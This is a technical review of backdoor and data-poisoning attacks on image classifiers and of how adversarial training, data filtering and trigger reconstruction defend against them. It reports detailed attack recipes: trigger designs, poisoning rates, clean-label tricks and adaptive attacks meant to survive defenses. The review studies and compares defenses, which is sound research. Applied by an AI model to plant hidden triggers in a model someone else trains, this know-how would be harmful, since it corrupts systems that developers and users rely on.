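The defender had about 12,800 clean images and stopped if accuracy on normal images fell by more than 2%. Neural Cleanse did best against the backdoor planted with 2,000 images, but only lowered the backdoor's success rate from 80.1% to 70.1%. With 8,000 poisoned images, no method lowered the rate by more than half a percentage point. Fine-tuning could remove the 2,000-image backdoor completely, but only with about 40% of the clean training set, or more than 500,000 images. These results are good evidence that the backdoor is hard to remove after training, but we can learn little from them about how it would fare against a developer who uses adversarial training from the start or adds a certificate to the model's predictions.

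The argument has a gap because a perturbation set contains every change within its size limit, however the attacker produced it. Schneider and colleagues generate their triggers with a simple rule for drawing squares rather than by optimization, but that doesn't exclude the triggers from the set. This is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect a certified model to resist small triggers.

The size of the triggers is a better reason to doubt that adversarial defenses would stop this backdoor, since both the patch and the blend exceed the usual perturbation limit. Adversarial training could still have some effect, because it changes what a network learns from all its training images, including the poisoned ones. One would have to test whether it helps or hurts.

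Some triggers are also adversarial perturbations. Schneider and colleagues' overview of earlier work lists adversarial perturbations among the known kinds of trigger and cites a 2018 attack by Liao and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' backdoor is a more recent example. They start from the same kind of class codes, then train a network to turn the codes into 1,000 faint patterns. They adjust the patterns by gradient descent until a surrogate model, a pretrained ResNet-18, tends to assign an image with a given pattern to that pattern's class. In effect, each pattern is a targeted universal perturbation for the surrogate. They then add the patterns to training images and change the labels.

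With two poisoned images per class on ImageNet, this attack succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the earlier blend. With eight per class, the two were almost equal, at 93.8% and 92.9%. The computed patterns were also much fainter. At 30 decibels, their average change was about 8/255, which is close to the usual budget, but some color values must have changed by more, so the patterns did not stay within it.

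Poisoning may not explain all of this success. The victim and the surrogate were again both ResNet-18s, and patterns computed on one ResNet-18 could push another partway toward the target class without any poisoning. On a vision transformer, a quite different kind of network, the attack succeeded only 5.1% of the time with two images per class, but 75.4% with eight. If the patterns work partly as ordinary perturbations, an adversarially trained victim might resist them better, but Lin and colleagues' main experiments instead tested methods for detecting and removing backdoors.

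The sources that Schneider and colleagues cite don't settle the matter either. They give two examples of defenses against adversarial examples. The first is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. The second comes from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), who actually designed it to protect training against poisoning, including backdoors. They also mention earlier evidence that ordinary adversarial training already gives some protection against poisoning, though it lowers performance. This counts against the claim.

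A stronger argument for the claim would be that adversarial training reinforces whatever label the training data gives an image. In a dirty-label poisoned image, the attacker chose that label, so the defense could strengthen the backdoor.

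## Standard adversarial training on poisoned images

Adversarial training changes every training image, including the poisoned ones, to make its label as hard as possible to predict, but keeps the label. Whether this strengthens or weakens the backdoor should depend on how much of the trigger remains after the change and whether the poisoned images are labeled correctly.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

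$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i,\, \theta)$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation of each image within the budget, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. With a budget of zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. One step of training goes as follows:

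1. Take a small batch of training images and their labels.
2. Run a few PGD steps on each image against the current weights. PGD moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss on the image's own label.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with the original labels.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the perturbed images and take the next batch. The next time an image comes up, the weights will have changed, so it needs a new perturbation.

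Step 2 takes most of the time. With five PGD steps, the program computes six gradients per weight update instead of one. Some developers therefore use a single large step, but this can fail badly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with a budget of 16/255. The network classified 76.62% of images correctly under the one-step attack and none under PGD. They think the training had produced something like a backdoor. The one-step perturbations contained a pattern specific to each class, and the network could classify images by that pattern instead of by the picture. When they added a penalty on patterns shared within a class, the failure did not occur.

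### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training gives partial protection against perturbations within the budget. Researchers usually measure this protection with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models and often found robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the original claims.

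Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. These were the most robust models for three datasets:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

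The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel reviewed it in July 2026, so these figures may understate what is now possible. They are much better than those on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that RobustBench published in late 2020, where an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0%, Mądry and colleagues' model had 44.04% and the best model had 65.87%. The best model today still misclassifies about one CIFAR-10 image in four under attack.

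Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal images. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

### What PGD does to a trigger

The linear classifier with 3,072 color values gives some idea of what happens to a poisoned image in step 2. Suppose that poisoning has raised the weights under a 3 × 3 sticker to 0.3, while all the other weights are still 0.05 in size. The sticker changes 27 values by 0.5 each, which adds about 4 points to the target class's score:

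$$27 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 4.1$$

The poisoned image has the target class as its label, so PGD tries to lower this score. With a budget of 8/255, it can remove very little of the sticker's contribution:

$$27 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.25$$

It can do far more to the other 3,045 values:

$$3045 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

This may cancel all the evidence for the label in the rest of the picture. The sticker is then almost the only thing left that predicts the label, so the weight update will tend to strengthen the network's response to it.

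By contrast, adversarial training should prevent the network from learning a trigger that fits within the budget. PGD can erase such a trigger completely from a poisoned image. It can also add the trigger to clean images of other classes, and it tends to do so once the network begins to respond to the trigger, because the trigger then raises the loss on the correct label. Since these images keep their correct labels, the network learns to ignore the trigger.

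### Stickers with correct labels

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of identical networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with PGD. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The poisoning was clean-label, and the only change to each poisoned image was a sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet.

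The training budget for MNIST was 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, with ten PGD steps, and for the other two datasets it was 8/255, with five steps. Researchers use a larger budget on MNIST because its images are nearly black and white, so a digit stays readable under much larger changes.

Weng and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, which is about half of the target class on the ten-class datasets. An ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the data, so the rate can't literally be 5% there. The figure presumably also means half of the target class.

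| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the backdoor much more successful on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the ordinary network had hardly learned it at all.

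In their clean-label attack, Turner and colleagues perturbed the poisoned images to obscure the real content. Adversarial training does the same to every image and recomputes the perturbation throughout training, so it may help the attacker.

The pattern held when Weng and colleagues made the attack weaker or harder to notice. Each cell below gives the backdoor's success rate after ordinary training, followed by the rate after adversarial training.

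| Change to the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker of one pixel (7 × 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| One fifth as many poisoned images | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Sticker in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark instead of a sticker | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
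| Blue removed from a small area | (gray images) | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

The second row probably matters most in practice. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could alter only a tenth of the images in one class would usually fail against the ordinary network but succeed against the adversarially trained one.

Weng and colleagues also tried interval bound propagation, a defense that doesn't use PGD. It passes the full range of allowed pixel values through the network, layer by layer, to get a guaranteed range for each class's score. Training then minimizes the loss for the worst combination of scores within those ranges, so many of the finished network's answers provably stay the same under any allowed change.

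On MNIST, the backdoor's success rate rose from 36.3% with ordinary training to 92.4% with interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, with a different network from the one in the main experiment, the success rate was already 99.9% with ordinary training, so the team lowered the poisoning rate to 0.5%. The success rate was then 81.8% with ordinary training and 100% with interval bounds. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds had a clean accuracy of only about 50%, but ordinary mistakes would not send every image to the same class.

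### Robust features

Weng and colleagues explain their results by the features each kind of network uses. They computed the gradient of each network's output with respect to the pixels to see which parts of an image affect the output most. In the adversarially trained network, these parts corresponded more closely to what a person would look at.

The explanation builds on earlier research into why adversarial examples exist. Photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. An ordinary network uses these patterns, but adversarial training makes them unreliable, so the network depends more on features that survive the perturbation. A sticker is such a feature, and the attacker has made sure it nearly always appears with the target class. The linear calculation above is consistent with this explanation.

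The trigger that removes blue seems to be an exception. Weng and colleagues call it a non-robust feature because people can hardly see it, yet adversarial training helped the network learn it. This is less puzzling if a robust feature is one that PGD cannot undo within the budget. Setting a pixel's blue value to zero may change it by 100 steps or more, and PGD can restore only 8 of them.

The paper presents its finding as a trade-off, in which making a network more robust to adversarial examples also makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, questions this framing and suggests the narrower claim that robust networks rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers more easily when the triggers are consistent with the label.

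Some of Weng and colleagues' own figures favor the narrower claim. They tested networks with extra layers that filter noise out of the internal features. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, these layers raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%, but robust accuracy stayed at 0%. On MNIST, adding the layers to an adversarially trained network lowered the backdoor's success rate from 67.2% to 20.8%, even though robust accuracy with both was 90.6%. Under a strict trade-off, vulnerability to the backdoor should have followed robust accuracy more closely.

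### Finding the backdoor afterwards

Adversarial training may make a backdoor easier to remove once it is there. Neural Cleanse, which depends on reconstructing the trigger, often fails when the trigger is complicated. Weng and colleagues tried it on a complex watermark:

| Dataset | Labels and training | Success before Neural Cleanse | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dirty labels, ordinary training | 99.7% | 39.3% |
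| CIFAR-10 | Clean labels, adversarial training | 92.7% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | Dirty labels, ordinary training | 96.3% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet | Clean labels, adversarial training | 49.7% | 4.0% |

On the ImageNet network, the reconstructed trigger also looked more like the real one after adversarial training. But the two rows for each dataset differ in the labels as well as the training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

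Searching the training data for poisoned images worked badly. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that look for unusual activity inside a network, and measured what share of the images each method removed were poisoned. With half of the target class in CIFAR-10 poisoned, the shares were 50.1% and 48.2%. With a tenth poisoned, they were 10.6% and 9.59%. Removing images of that class at random would work about as well. Both methods had done much better on dirty-label data with ordinary training at the 5% poisoning rate, where the shares were 81.6% and 100%, but that comparison changes both the labels and the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

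### Backdoors and spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) found the opposite in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, where adversarial training prevented the backdoor almost completely. They started from a theory of why backdoors are possible.

Suppose one corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every normal picture of a digit. A linear classifier can give this pixel any weight without changing its answer on normal pictures, because the weight is always multiplied by 0. An attacker can exploit this by adding poisoned images that all have a bright corner pixel and the target label. Training can then make the weight large, so that the classifier responds to the pixel while its accuracy on normal digits stays the same.

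Manoj and Blum call the amount of such freedom memorization capacity, the "excess capacity" of their title. It is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a type of classifier can label in any way at all while still classifying normal data correctly. They prove two results for problems with two classes, dirty labels and a learner that chooses a classifier with no training errors:

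- If the classifier has enough capacity to label at least one group of triggered inputs freely, the attacker can plant a backdoor by adding enough poisoned examples.
- If it has no such capacity, no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed.

A linear classifier's capacity is often easy to estimate. If pictures have $d$ pixel values but normal data vary in only $s$ independent directions, the capacity is at least $d-s$ when the attacker may add any fixed pattern. With enough unused directions, even a random pattern will usually work as a trigger. If normal data fill the whole space of possible inputs, a linear classifier has no spare capacity, and the attacker cannot plant a backdoor.

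Adversarial training should reduce the spare capacity near the training data, because the network has to give the right answer on perturbed images as well as normal ones. Manoj and Blum express this requirement as a robust loss. For a classifier $h$ and a perturbation set $P(x)$ around each image, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in P(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') \neq y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the robust loss is the share of examples for which at least one allowed change produces an error.

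If the trigger is one of the allowed changes, a classifier with low robust loss on clean images must give the correct answer when someone adds the trigger. It therefore disagrees with the false labels on the poisoned images, which raises its robust loss on the training data. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, either training gives a classifier that resists the backdoor, or the robust loss stays high and the learner can reject the data as corrupted.

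The proof assumes that the learner knows which changes to allow for and can minimize the robust loss exactly. Nobody knows how to do this minimization efficiently for neural networks in general, so Manoj and Blum also ran an experiment with PGD.

### A faint trigger with false labels

They used MNIST and a small network, with an X in the top left corner as the trigger. The X changed pixel values by at most 0.3, which was also the budget for adversarial training. The poisoning was dirty-label. After ordinary training, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time at every poisoning rate from 5% to 30%. The results for adversarial training were very different. These are for the target digit 0:

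| Poisoning rate | Backdoor success | Training error | Expected training error if the network gets every poisoned image "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| 15% | 1% | 17% | 18% |
| 20% | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 30% | 5% | 33% | 34% |

The highest success rate for any target digit was 6%, for the digit 9 with 30% poisoning.

The last column is a calculation from Manoj and Blum's figures. If $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate and $e$ the error rate on clean test images, a network that disagrees with every poisoned label should have a training error of about

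$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e$$

The measured errors are close to this, which suggests that the network fitted the clean images and hardly any of the poisoned ones. The ordinary network had a training error of 1%, so it must have fitted nearly all the images of both kinds. The adversarially trained network also had a low error on clean test images, 3% at poisoning rates up to 20% and 6% at a rate of 30%.

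The extra training error could warn a developer that the data are poisoned, as Manoj and Blum suggest, but only at high poisoning rates. At 5% poisoning, the robust loss on the training data rose from 0.09 to 0.13, and the measurement had a margin of about 0.02. A backdoor that needs only 0.15% of the data, like the one Turner and colleagues reproduced, would raise the loss too little to notice.

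The experiment was also small. The network went through the data only twice, and a larger network trained for longer might memorize the poisoned images one by one. But the ordinary network learned the backdoor in two passes, so lack of training time alone can't explain why the adversarially trained one didn't.

### When do the labels conflict?

Both papers trained networks on MNIST with PGD and a budget of 0.3, yet the backdoor succeeded 67.2% of the time in one experiment and at most 6% in the other. The difference in labels may explain this gap, but neither paper tests that.

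Suppose that the training data contain a picture $x$ of a 7 with its correct label, and a poisoned copy $x+\tau$ with the label 0. For the robust loss to be zero on both, the network must answer 7 for every image within the budget of the first and 0 for every image within the budget of the second. This is impossible if the two sets have an image in common. They do whenever the trigger changes no value by more than twice the budget:

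$$\|\tau\|_\infty \le 2\epsilon$$

The image halfway between the two is then in both sets. For example, if a color value is 100 in the original and 112 in the poisoned copy, and the budget is 8, the allowed ranges are 92 to 108 and 104 to 120. An image with the value 106 would need both labels.

In Manoj and Blum's experiment, the trigger was at most 0.3, less than twice the budget (0.6), so each poisoned image conflicted with its original. Clean images outnumbered poisoned ones even at the highest poisoning rate, so the network could reach a lower loss by fitting the clean ones.

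The contradiction is strict only if the training data also contains the original image. If the attacker replaced the original, a similar conflict should still arise in practice, because a network that has learned to recognize 7s robustly from other pictures will usually classify the missing original and images close to it correctly too.

Clean-label poisoning avoids this conflict. A speed limit sign and the same sign with a yellow square have the same label, so the network can reach zero robust loss on both, whatever the size of the square. This fits what Weng and colleagues found.

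But the labels are not the only difference between the two experiments:

| | Weng and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned images | Correct | False |
| Trigger on MNIST | 3 × 3 sticker | X in a corner |
| Largest change per value | Probably well over the budget | At most 0.3, within the budget |
| Budget on MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Poisoning rate | 5% in the main test | 5% to 30% |
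| Backdoor success with ordinary training | 17.2% | 100% |
| Backdoor success with adversarial training | 67.2% | 0% to 6% |

The main text of Weng and colleagues' paper gives the size of the stickers but not their contrast. A white sticker on the black background of an MNIST digit would change pixel values by 1.0, more than three times the budget. If the stickers were white, the experiments differ in how much the trigger changes pixel values as well as in labels, and either difference could explain the results. The backdoors also had different success rates to begin with. One already worked 100% of the time and could not get stronger, while the other worked 17.2% of the time and had a lot of room to improve.

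Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that trigger size matters even when the labels are correct. They added a faint, class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 training image. An ordinary network learned the patterns instead of the pictures, and its accuracy on clean images fell to between 9.85% and 17.5%. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was between 86.32% and 86.95%. The patterns changed pixel values by only 4/255 to 8/255, so adversarial training apparently did not help small triggers with correct labels as it helped Weng and colleagues' stickers. The comparison is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues altered every training image and did not measure whether the patterns could make the network predict a chosen class.

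Label type and trigger size together give four cases. The table shows what the argument predicts for each, and which experiment bears on it.

| | Trigger within the budget | Trigger more than twice the budget |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | The labels conflict and the backdoor should fail, as Manoj and Blum found | No conflict, so the backdoor should survive |
| Correct labels | No conflict, but the network learns to ignore the trigger on other classes; Zhao and colleagues' result is consistent with this | No conflict, and adversarial training may strengthen the backdoor, as Weng and colleagues probably found |

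The outcome is harder to predict when a trigger is between one and two times the size of the perturbation budget. If the poisoned images have false labels, the trigger still creates a conflict, but PGD can't add the whole trigger to a clean image, so the network may learn to ignore only a weaker version of it.

If this explanation is right, trigger size determines whether adversarial training can stop a backdoor, and the labels matter mainly because they affect how hard the backdoor is to plant. Schneider and colleagues' universal backdoor uses false labels, so its patch and blend triggers belong in the top right cell. On a gray background, even the blend changes values by at least 25/255, which is more than twice the usual budget (16/255). Schneider and colleagues may therefore be right that adversarial training would not stop their own attack. But their claim about backdoors in general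 is too broad, since Manoj and Blum's adversarially trained network resisted a backdoor that worked every time after ordinary training.

The argument also implies that training against a different or larger set of perturbations could stop more backdoors. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the choice of perturbation set matters.

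## Adversarial training redesigned for triggers

In standard adversarial training, PGD can change every color value by a few steps. Gao and colleagues compared this per-pixel set of perturbations with three others. The first limits the L2 length of the whole change. The second limits how far the change shifts a network's internal activations, a rough stand-in for human perception. The third consists of spatial perturbations, which move pixels slightly without recoloring them, so the picture looks a little warped.

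The team poisoned CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with each set at several budgets. Two of their triggers gave opposite results. One was a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch on 250 correctly labeled images of the target class (0.5% of the training data). The other was a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into 5% of the training images, which were given false labels.

| Trigger | Training | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
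|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 100% | 94.8% |
| Patch | Per-pixel, 12/255 | 100% | about 80% |
| Patch | Per-pixel, 16/255 | close to 0% | about 70% |
| Patch | Spatial, 0.025 | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| Blend | Ordinary | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Blend | Per-pixel, 4/255 | 4.6% | 87.2% |

Larger per-pixel budgets made the patch more successful up to 12/255, which agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that adversarial training strengthens stickers. The effect reversed at 16/255, but at that budget the network had lost about 25 points of clean accuracy. Spatial training stopped the patch with less than half that loss. But it only lowered the blend's success rate to about 80%, while per-pixel training worked against the blend at the smallest budget tested.

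The perturbations have to be adversarial to work this well. Gao and colleagues also trained networks on randomly warped or randomly noisy images. At similar clean accuracy, the patch trigger still succeeded 45.0% of the time after training with random warping, and the blended trigger succeeded 56.9% of the time after training with random noise.

### Why a small shift can erase a checkerboard

Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial perturbations easily distort a patch. For a checkerboard, simple arithmetic supports this. A spatial perturbation takes the value of each pixel from a slightly shifted point in the original image:

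$$x'(u,v) = x(u+\Delta u,\; v+\Delta v)$$

The budget of 0.025 limits the size of the shift. If image coordinates run from −1 to 1 in each direction, as in most software for this purpose, 0.025 is 0.4 of a pixel on a CIFAR-10 image. The shifted point then lies between pixels, and its value is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. For a shift of 0.4 pixels both sideways and down, the weights are 0.36 for the original pixel, 0.24 each for the neighbors beside and below it, and 0.16 for the diagonal neighbor.

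On a checkerboard, the diagonal neighbor has the same color as the pixel itself and the other two have the opposite color. A white pixel (1.0) therefore becomes

$$0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$$

and a black pixel (0.0) becomes

$$0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$$

The contrast falls from 1.0 to 0.04, and the checkerboard turns almost uniformly gray. Per-pixel training at 8/255 could reduce the contrast by only about 0.06. A large, smooth picture such as Hello Kitty hardly changes under the same shift, because most neighboring pixels have similar values.

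If this explanation is right, spatial training may do worse against plain stickers. A small shift alters only the edges of a solid square, such as the yellow one on Gu and colleagues' stop signs. Gao and colleagues' single-corner patches were checkerboards or random patterns of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels, so their results don't show how spatial training does against a larger, single-color square. The squares in Schneider and colleagues' universal patch are 8 × 8 pixels, so small shifts might also disrupt them less.

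### Does a trigger have to fit within the budget?

The blend result is surprising because the trigger almost certainly exceeded the budget of 4/255. A blend replaces the image $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t$$

where $t$ is the trigger picture and $\alpha$ its opacity. Each color value therefore changes by $\alpha(t-x)$, and the largest possible change is $\alpha$ itself, when the trigger is white and the image black or the reverse. To guarantee that no value changes by more than 4/255, the opacity would have to be below 1.6%.

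Gao and colleagues do not report the opacity of their Hello Kitty trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, used the same trigger at 10% opacity, so it could change a single pixel value by up to 25/255. On CIFAR-10, per-pixel adversarial training began to weaken this backdoor at a budget of 2/255, and at 8/255 the attack's success rate was 3.37%.

A trigger can thus exceed three times the budget at its strongest points and still fail. This contradicts the prediction, based on conflicting labels, that a backdoor with false labels should survive if its trigger exceeds twice the budget. The prediction still holds for patches. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested patches with false labels, which kept a 100% success rate after adversarial training at 8/255.

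The rule probably fails because it depends only on the largest change to any value, and most of a blend's changes are smaller. At 10% opacity, a white trigger over mid-gray changes a value by about 13/255, of which PGD can undo 8/255. A black or white sticker changes the same gray by about 127/255, and PGD can still undo only 8/255. In a linear classifier with weights that match the trigger, PGD would remove about 60% of such a blend's contribution to the score but only 6% of the sticker's. The two triggers have nearly the same L2 length, 2.8 for the blend and 2.6 for a 3 × 3 sticker, so the blend is vulnerable because it spreads the change thinly over the whole image.

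PGD can also add more than half of this blend to clean images of other classes, so the network learns to ignore a weakened trigger. In these experiments it hardly responded to the full-strength trigger either, though in principle it still could have.

Schneider and colleagues' universal blend may therefore be easier to stop than the size rule implies. At the usual budget, PGD can undo roughly a third of the blend's change to a mid-gray pixel value. Their patch should be much harder to weaken this way.

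Adversarial training can also stop stickers that exceed its budget, which the linear calculation doesn't predict. Per-pixel training at 16/255 stopped Gao and colleagues' checkerboard, although a black or white pixel changes a gray background by eight times that much.

### Combining two kinds of perturbation

A developer normally doesn't know which trigger an attacker used. Gao and colleagues therefore combined spatial perturbations of 0.025 with per-pixel perturbations of 2/255, a method they called composite adversarial training. They tested it on seven backdoors. BadNets now had false labels, and for the patch attacks they poisoned 1% of the images.

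| Attack | Success with ordinary training | Success with combined method |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3 × 3 checkerboard | 100% | 2.60% |
| BadNets, 2 × 2 checkerboard | 100% | 1.83% |
| BadNets, 2 × 2 random pattern | 98.54% | 1.40% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 88.64% | 0.18% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | 98.47% | 3.74% |
| Blend, random pattern | 100% | 5.48% |
| WaNet, which warps the image slightly | 95.04% | 1.82% |
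| Average | 97.24% | 2.44% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a trained model, was more accurate at 88.2% and left an average attack success rate of 7.77%. Unlike the combined method, though, it needs trusted clean images.

The spatial perturbations seem essential against patches. Pairing them with L2 or perceptual perturbations instead of per-pixel ones gave similar results, but combining per-pixel and perceptual perturbations failed against both BadNets and the attack by Turner and colleagues. The journal version of Gao and colleagues' paper concludes that adversarial training with common perturbations works only against certain trigger patterns.

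It is less clear whether the method also protects well against ordinary adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues report clean accuracy and backdoor success rates but not robust accuracy, and their per-pixel budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual one.

They also tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of adversarial training. The attacker computes small changes to 1% of the training images, which keep their correct labels, so that training teaches the network to respond to a trigger that never appears in the training data. With changes of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 48.68% of the time after ordinary training, but only 2.49% of the time after per-pixel adversarial training at 8/255.

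This is weak evidence that adversarial training withstands informed attackers. An attacker who knew about per-pixel training at 8/255 could defeat it with a visible sticker, which requires no computation. Gao and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only against per-pixel training, so their results don't show how the combined method would fare against it.

### Removing the images that resist perturbation

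Zhao and Wressnegger kept the standard per-pixel perturbations and changed the training data. They noticed that a sticker makes a poisoned image unusually hard to attack. A network that has learned the backdoor classifies the image by its sticker, and a tiny perturbation can barely weaken a black-and-white pattern. Clean images have no sticker, so the same perturbation usually changes the predicted label.

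Images with blends or other faint triggers that cover the whole image behave more like clean images. The network's response depends on many small changes, and PGD can counteract them all at once. Zhao and Wressnegger describe these triggers as subtly entangled with the image's normal features. A search for resistant images will miss them, but these are the triggers that adversarial training suppresses.

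Their method uses both facts:

1. Train a network normally on all the data for 20 passes. It will learn any backdoor.
2. Perturb every training image by up to 2/255 in five gradient steps, so as to raise the loss on its given label.
3. Discard the images whose loss is still low. An automatic threshold separates the low-loss group from the high-loss group, so the developer doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate.
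4. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, with PGD and a budget of 8/255.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The original poisoning rate was 10%, except for Turner and colleagues' attack, where it was 5%.

| Attack | Poisoning rate after filtering | Success: filter, then ordinary training | Success: adversarial training, no filter | Success: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
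| BadNets (patch) | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trojan (patch) | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Turner and colleagues (patch, correct labels) | 0.00% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-aware (stripes that vary by image) | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blend (whole image) | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA (whole image, varies by image) | 10.49% | 100% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| WaNet (whole-image warp) | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

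For six of the seven attacks, nearly all the protection comes from one of the two steps. The filter removes the patches, and adversarial training suppresses the whole-image triggers. Neither step alone stopped the seventh, the input-aware attack. About 130 of its poisoned images got through the filter, enough to implant the backdoor with ordinary training. Adversarial training then reduced the attack's success rate to 6.88%, perhaps because so few poisoned images were left. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training can suppress even strong triggers when the poisoning rate is low.

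Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and adding the filter lowered it only slightly more on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the seven attacks, clean accuracy was 82.9% with the filter and 83.4% without it, while robust accuracy was 47.2% with it and 46.7% without it. The combined procedure also worked on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign images. Average attack success rates were 1.83% and 1.29%, respectively, compared with 58.21% and 55.35% for adversarial training alone.

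The filter can throw away a lot of good data, however. On the unpoisoned traffic signs, it kept only 49% of the images, and the final network's clean accuracy was 87.4% instead of 89.3%. Very heavy poisoning is another problem. When Zhao and Wressnegger raised the poisoning rate to 20%, WaNet succeeded 14.28% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%. WaNet also adds noisy images to the training data, so it altered 60% of the data in total.

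None of the seven attacks, all previously published, was designed to evade this filter. A plain sticker with correct labels at a low poisoning rate might evade it. The filter can recognize a poisoned image only if the normally trained network relies on the sticker, and in Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with fewer poisoned images, the network hardly relied on it. The filter might keep most of those images because they are as easy to perturb as clean ones. Adversarial training could then implant the backdoor, as it did in that test. Turner and colleagues' attack doesn't test this possibility, since its perturbed images make even a normally trained network rely on the trigger.

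### Simulating a poisoner in every batch

Schneider and colleagues cited the defense by Geiping and colleagues as one against adversarial examples, but it trains a network on simulated poisons. Geiping and colleagues designed it mainly for poisoning that doesn't use a trigger pattern. In this kind of attack, the attacker picks one photograph, such as a picture of a bird, and wants the finished network to classify it as a dog. To achieve this, the attacker slightly alters some training images of dogs without changing their labels or the photograph of the bird.

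For each batch of training images, the defense simulates such an attack on the network as it currently is:

1. Split the batch at random into simulated poisons and simulated targets. In the main experiments, each image had a 75% chance of becoming a poison.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets. The defense uses the most common class among the poisons, because real poisoners tend to alter images from the class they are aiming for.
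3. Perturb the poisons for five steps, so that training on them would push the network toward the wrong label on the targets.
4. Put both groups back into one batch with their original labels and update the weights.

Step 3 can use any known poisoning method. The strongest in these experiments was gradient matching. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights when the targets have the wrong label, and $g_p$ the same gradient for the poisons with their own labels. The method looks for perturbations that minimize

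$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

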